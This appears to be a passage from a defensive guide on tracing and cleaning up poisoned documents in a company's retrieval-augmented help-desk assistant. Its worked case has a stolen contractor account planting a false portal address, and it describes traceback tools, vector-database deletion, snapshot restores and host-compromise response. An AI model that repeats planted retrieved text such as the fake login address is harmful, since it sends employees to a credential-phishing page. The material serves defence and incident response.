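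The upload handler already logs the sender, the time, the file name and a hash. The ingestion service should add to that entry at each later step, so that every file ends up with one record like this (with shortened hashes and identifiers):

```json
{
  "file_id": "u-20261102-0417",
  "source": "supplier portal",
  "account": "vpn-contractor",
  "received": "2026-11-02T14:05:31Z",
  "declared_name": "vpn-guide-v7.pdf",
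  "file_sha256": "9f2c...e41a",
  "text_sha256": "51b8...07cd",
  "converter": "pdf-converter 4.2.1",
  "embedding_model": "embed-3, revision 2",
  "collection": "vendor-guides",
  "chunk_ids": ["c81e...01", "c81e...02", "(28 more)"],
  "derived_from": [],
  "checks": {
    "type_and_size": "passed",
    "hidden_text": "passed",
    "injection_score": 0.02,
    "new_addresses": "1 found, approved by reviewer 12"
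  }
}
```

If the converter has a flaw, its version number identifies every file that needs converting again. Searching for the file's hash shows whether another account uploaded the same file, but misses copies that differ by even one byte. In this case, the checks also show that the false address got through because a reviewer approved it, so the help desk should look at what else that reviewer approved.

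The company should keep these records on a separate machine, where the ingestion service can add entries but not change or delete them. Otherwise an intruder in the database could remove the evidence along with the chunks.

### From a wrong answer to its source

The help desk also needs a log of what the model read. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) records the ranked search results, the chunks that entered the prompt, each chunk's position in it, and the full prompt and answer. Rerunning the search later is a poor substitute because the store may have changed. The log contains employees' questions and company documents, so it needs the same access limits as the documents.

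For the false portal, a text search of the five logged chunks is enough to find the address. Other cases are harder, because the model may have paraphrased a chunk, combined several or made the mistake by itself.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for sorting wrong answers. If the retrieved chunks lacked the necessary information, the error is classed as a retrieval failure. If they contained it but don't support the answer, the error is classed as a model failure. If they contained it and support the answer, a person investigates. The rule's classification matched the planted cause in 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers.

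Poisoning can pass both tests. If the search returns both the genuine portal page and the false one, the chunks contain the right address but also support the wrong answer. Investigators should therefore look for chunks that contradict each other.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which it describes as the first system for tracing poisoned texts in RAG. The system starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user reported. It retrieves five texts and asks a language model whether each one is written to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets the flagged texts aside and searches again until it has five that the model classifies as harmless. Against three attacks on three question sets, it classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned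 ones. It can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers, because those answers have no clear link to the poisoned text.

A poisoned text can also mislead the model that judges it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested RAGForensics on Phantom, an attack that they used to make the system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 79% of the poisoned texts in one question set and 87% in another. The researchers' own tool, RAGOrigin, relies on measurements instead:

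1. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model five at a time. It stops when only half of the groups tried so far have reproduced the wrong answer. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, 20 texts remain under suspicion.
2. It scores each of these texts on its similarity to the question, how well a small model can predict the question from the text, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the text and question. It converts the three scores to a common scale and averages them.
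3. It divides the texts into two clusters by average score and labels the higher cluster as poisoned.

In an invented example, a chunk containing the false address scores 1.2, 1.0 and 1.7, averaging 1.3. The genuine portal page scores 1.1, 0.9 and −0.8, averaging 0.4. Both fit the question, but only the chunk with the false address makes the wrong answer likely.

Across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts it examined. Removing the texts it flagged cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per answer on a machine with eight GPUs, and it worked about as well on a store of 16.7 million texts.

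The clustering step always labels something as poisoned, even if the model made the mistake on its own. A suggested safeguard is to first ask the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the documents are probably not the cause. This test recognised 97% of the wrong answers collected without an attack.

Both tools also rely on honest user reports. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong, and the tool might then flag the genuine policy page for removal. The RAGOrigin paper recommends having a person verify the results, and the help desk should do so before deleting anything.

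Deleting a whole chunk can remove useful text if an attacker changed only one sentence of a manual. Cui and Liu's tool, RAGCharacter, blanks out chunks, then sentences, then phrases in the logged prompt, and reruns the model to see when the wrong answer disappears. Depending on the attack, its F1 score for overlap with the planted text ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. It examines only the logged prompt, so it can't find planted chunks that ranked too low to be included. Those chunks may move up once the help desk deletes the ones above them.

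*AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights to trace answers, but these are internal values that a company usually can't see if it uses a model through an API.

These tools explain one answer at a time. Once the help desk has identified a bad chunk, it can use the ingestion record to find the account that uploaded it, and then everything else that account uploaded.

### Following 1,200 chunks

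In this case, the contractor confirms that someone stole its password. According to the records, the account uploaded 40 documents on the afternoon and evening of 2 November, and the pipeline cut them into 1,200 chunks. The help desk learns of the theft on the morning of 11 November. The database keeps three copies of the collection and takes a snapshot every night.

| Place | What the help desk finds | How it finds it |
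|---|---|---|
| File storage | 40 original files | Account and upload time |
| Live index | 1,200 records | The 40 file identifiers |
| Two replicas | 2,400 more records | The same search on each node |
| Answer log | 310 answers with at least one of the chunks in the prompt | Chunk identifiers |
| Answer cache | 45 of those answers, ready for reuse | Answer identifiers |
| Summaries | 3 summaries, stored as 12 new chunks | The "derived_from" field |
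| Nightly snapshots | 9 snapshots, each with the 1,200 chunks | Snapshot dates |

Deleting the 40 original files would not change any answer, because the pipeline copied their text into the database and the assistant searches only that copy. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, reports an experiment in which the model kept reading a withdrawn poisoned document until someone rebuilt the searchable collection. Deleting only the chunks would also fail if a scheduled job imports everything in the contractor's folder, because the job would add them again that night.

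The cache must be cleaned separately because cached answers are returned without a new search. Some caches reuse an answer for any question with a similar meaning, so one poisoned answer can reach employees who worded their questions differently. If the help desk can't identify the affected entries from the log, it should empty the whole cache.

Summaries are the easiest copies to miss. The company's own software wrote them, so they have new file identifiers and list an internal account as their source. Unless the pipeline passes on the "external" label, an outsider's text becomes internal once the assistant summarises it. The help desk should search for anything derived from the 40 files, then for anything derived from those results, and continue until it finds nothing new.

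### What deletion leaves on disk

Vector databases usually hide a deleted record first and remove it later. To avoid slow disk operations during searches, Qdrant marks the record as deleted and ignores it in future queries. Its vacuum optimizer rebuilds the affected segment, a part of the stored data, without the marked records, but by default only after they exceed 20% of the segment. If the 1,200 chunks are in a segment of 100,000, they make up only 1.2% of it and could stay on disk for a long time.

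Weaviate uses a similar method, according to its *vector index* page. The database marks deleted objects with records called tombstones and cleans up periodically, at an interval the operator can set. Keyword search often works this way too. According to Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*, the Lucene search library marks a deleted document by setting one bit and reclaims the space only when it merges segments.

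Hidden records don't normally return to search results. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 270 deletion trials on five systems, and no deleted record appeared in the top 40 results afterwards. The paper also argues that a deleted record continues to influence searches, because the average of the top five vectors shifted. But deleting one of the top five lets another record in, which also shifts the average. The main comparison used deletions from outside the top five, so it doesn't rule out this simpler explanation.

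Data left on disk after deletion matters more when it is confidential. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records through Chroma's API. The API no longer returned them, but the researchers recovered all 500 vectors from the index file on disk. In a separate test on 98 biographies, they recovered about a quarter of the people's names using a model that reconstructs text from embeddings.

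Hiding the record is enough to keep a false portal address out of the assistant's answers. If the contractor's files included personal data, the company should copy the remaining records into a new collection, switch the assistant to it and delete the old one. Backups of the old collection would still contain the data.

### When an old snapshot brings the chunks back

Suppose a disk fails on 15 November and an administrator restores the 9 November snapshot. All 1,200 chunks become searchable again. Their identifiers are valid, and any signatures on their embeddings still pass verification.

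The company can prevent a database restore from bringing back withdrawn content by keeping a withdrawal list, which identifies every withdrawn file and every summary made from one. The list has to be stored outside the database, or the restore would replace it with an older version. After any restore, the ingestion service deletes every record that matches the list before the assistant reconnects. The assistant can also check the list at query time and discard any withdrawn chunk, which protects against copies that the help desk missed.

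The snapshot from 1 November contains none of the 40 documents, but restoring it would also lose nine days of legitimate changes. It is better to make a new snapshot after deleting the documents, test it, and then delete the nine bad snapshots. If investigators need one of these as evidence, the company should store it away from the ordinary backups so that nobody restores it by mistake.

### Responding to poisoned content

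The help desk should stop the harm before it cleans up the storage:

1. Block the contractor's account and pause any scheduled imports from it.
2. Add the 40 files and the three summaries to the withdrawal list, so that the assistant stops using them at once.
3. Remove the affected answers from the cache.
4. Delete the records, and count the matches on every node. A replica that was offline during the deletion may still have its old copy.
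5. Rebuild the index if necessary, then repeat the reported question and the usual test queries.
6. Review the answers that employees have already received.

Most of the 310 logged answers may be harmless, because a chunk can be in the prompt without affecting the answer. The reviewer should start with answers that include an address, phone number or command found only in the withdrawn documents. Suppose this search finds 22 answers, which went to 19 employees, including those who received a cached copy. The company should contact all 19 directly. Anyone who entered a password at the false portal should change it, and the company should check recent logins to that account.

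The thief may have had the password before 2 November, so the help desk can withhold the account's earlier documents from the assistant and ask the contractor for hashes of the genuine files. It can then restore any file with a matching hash without another full review.

### Responding to a suspected host compromise

Tracing and deletion work only if the database and the logs are accurate. Cui and Liu exclude infrastructure tampering from the scope of their method. An attacker who can write files or run code on the database host may have changed the records, the logs or the programs an investigator would use to inspect them.

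The company should treat the host as compromised if a restore changed files outside the data directory, or if the database started an unfamiliar program or contacted an unknown address. It should do the same if a vulnerable version of the database restored an archive with unsafe links or paths, even without other signs of an attack.

Deleting the snapshot does not undo what it did. If the restore replaced /srv/app/start.sh, the attacker's script is still there and will run at the next start. If the attacker's code has already run, it may have copied keys or created a scheduled job that has no connection to the snapshot. The response has to cover the whole machine:

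1. **Isolate the host.** Block its network connections from outside the machine, but leave it running. Switching it off erases the memory, and a restart could run a planted script.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the memory and then the disk. Keep the snapshot, its hash and any logs stored on other machines, and examine the copies on a separate computer.
3. **Replace credentials.** From a clean machine, cancel and replace every password, key and certificate that the host held or could read. This should happen alongside the evidence work, because isolating the host doesn't stop an attacker from using stolen keys elsewhere.
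4. **Check connected systems.** Look for misuse of the old credentials, and examine other machines that the host could reach.
5. **Rebuild the machine.** Install a clean system and a database version without the flaw. Don't copy programs, settings or index files from the old disk.

Because every record is now in doubt, the company should rebuild the collections from the original files rather than only withdraw the 40 documents. It should first check the files against the hashes in the ingestion records. If those records were on the compromised host, it has to confirm the files with their senders instead.
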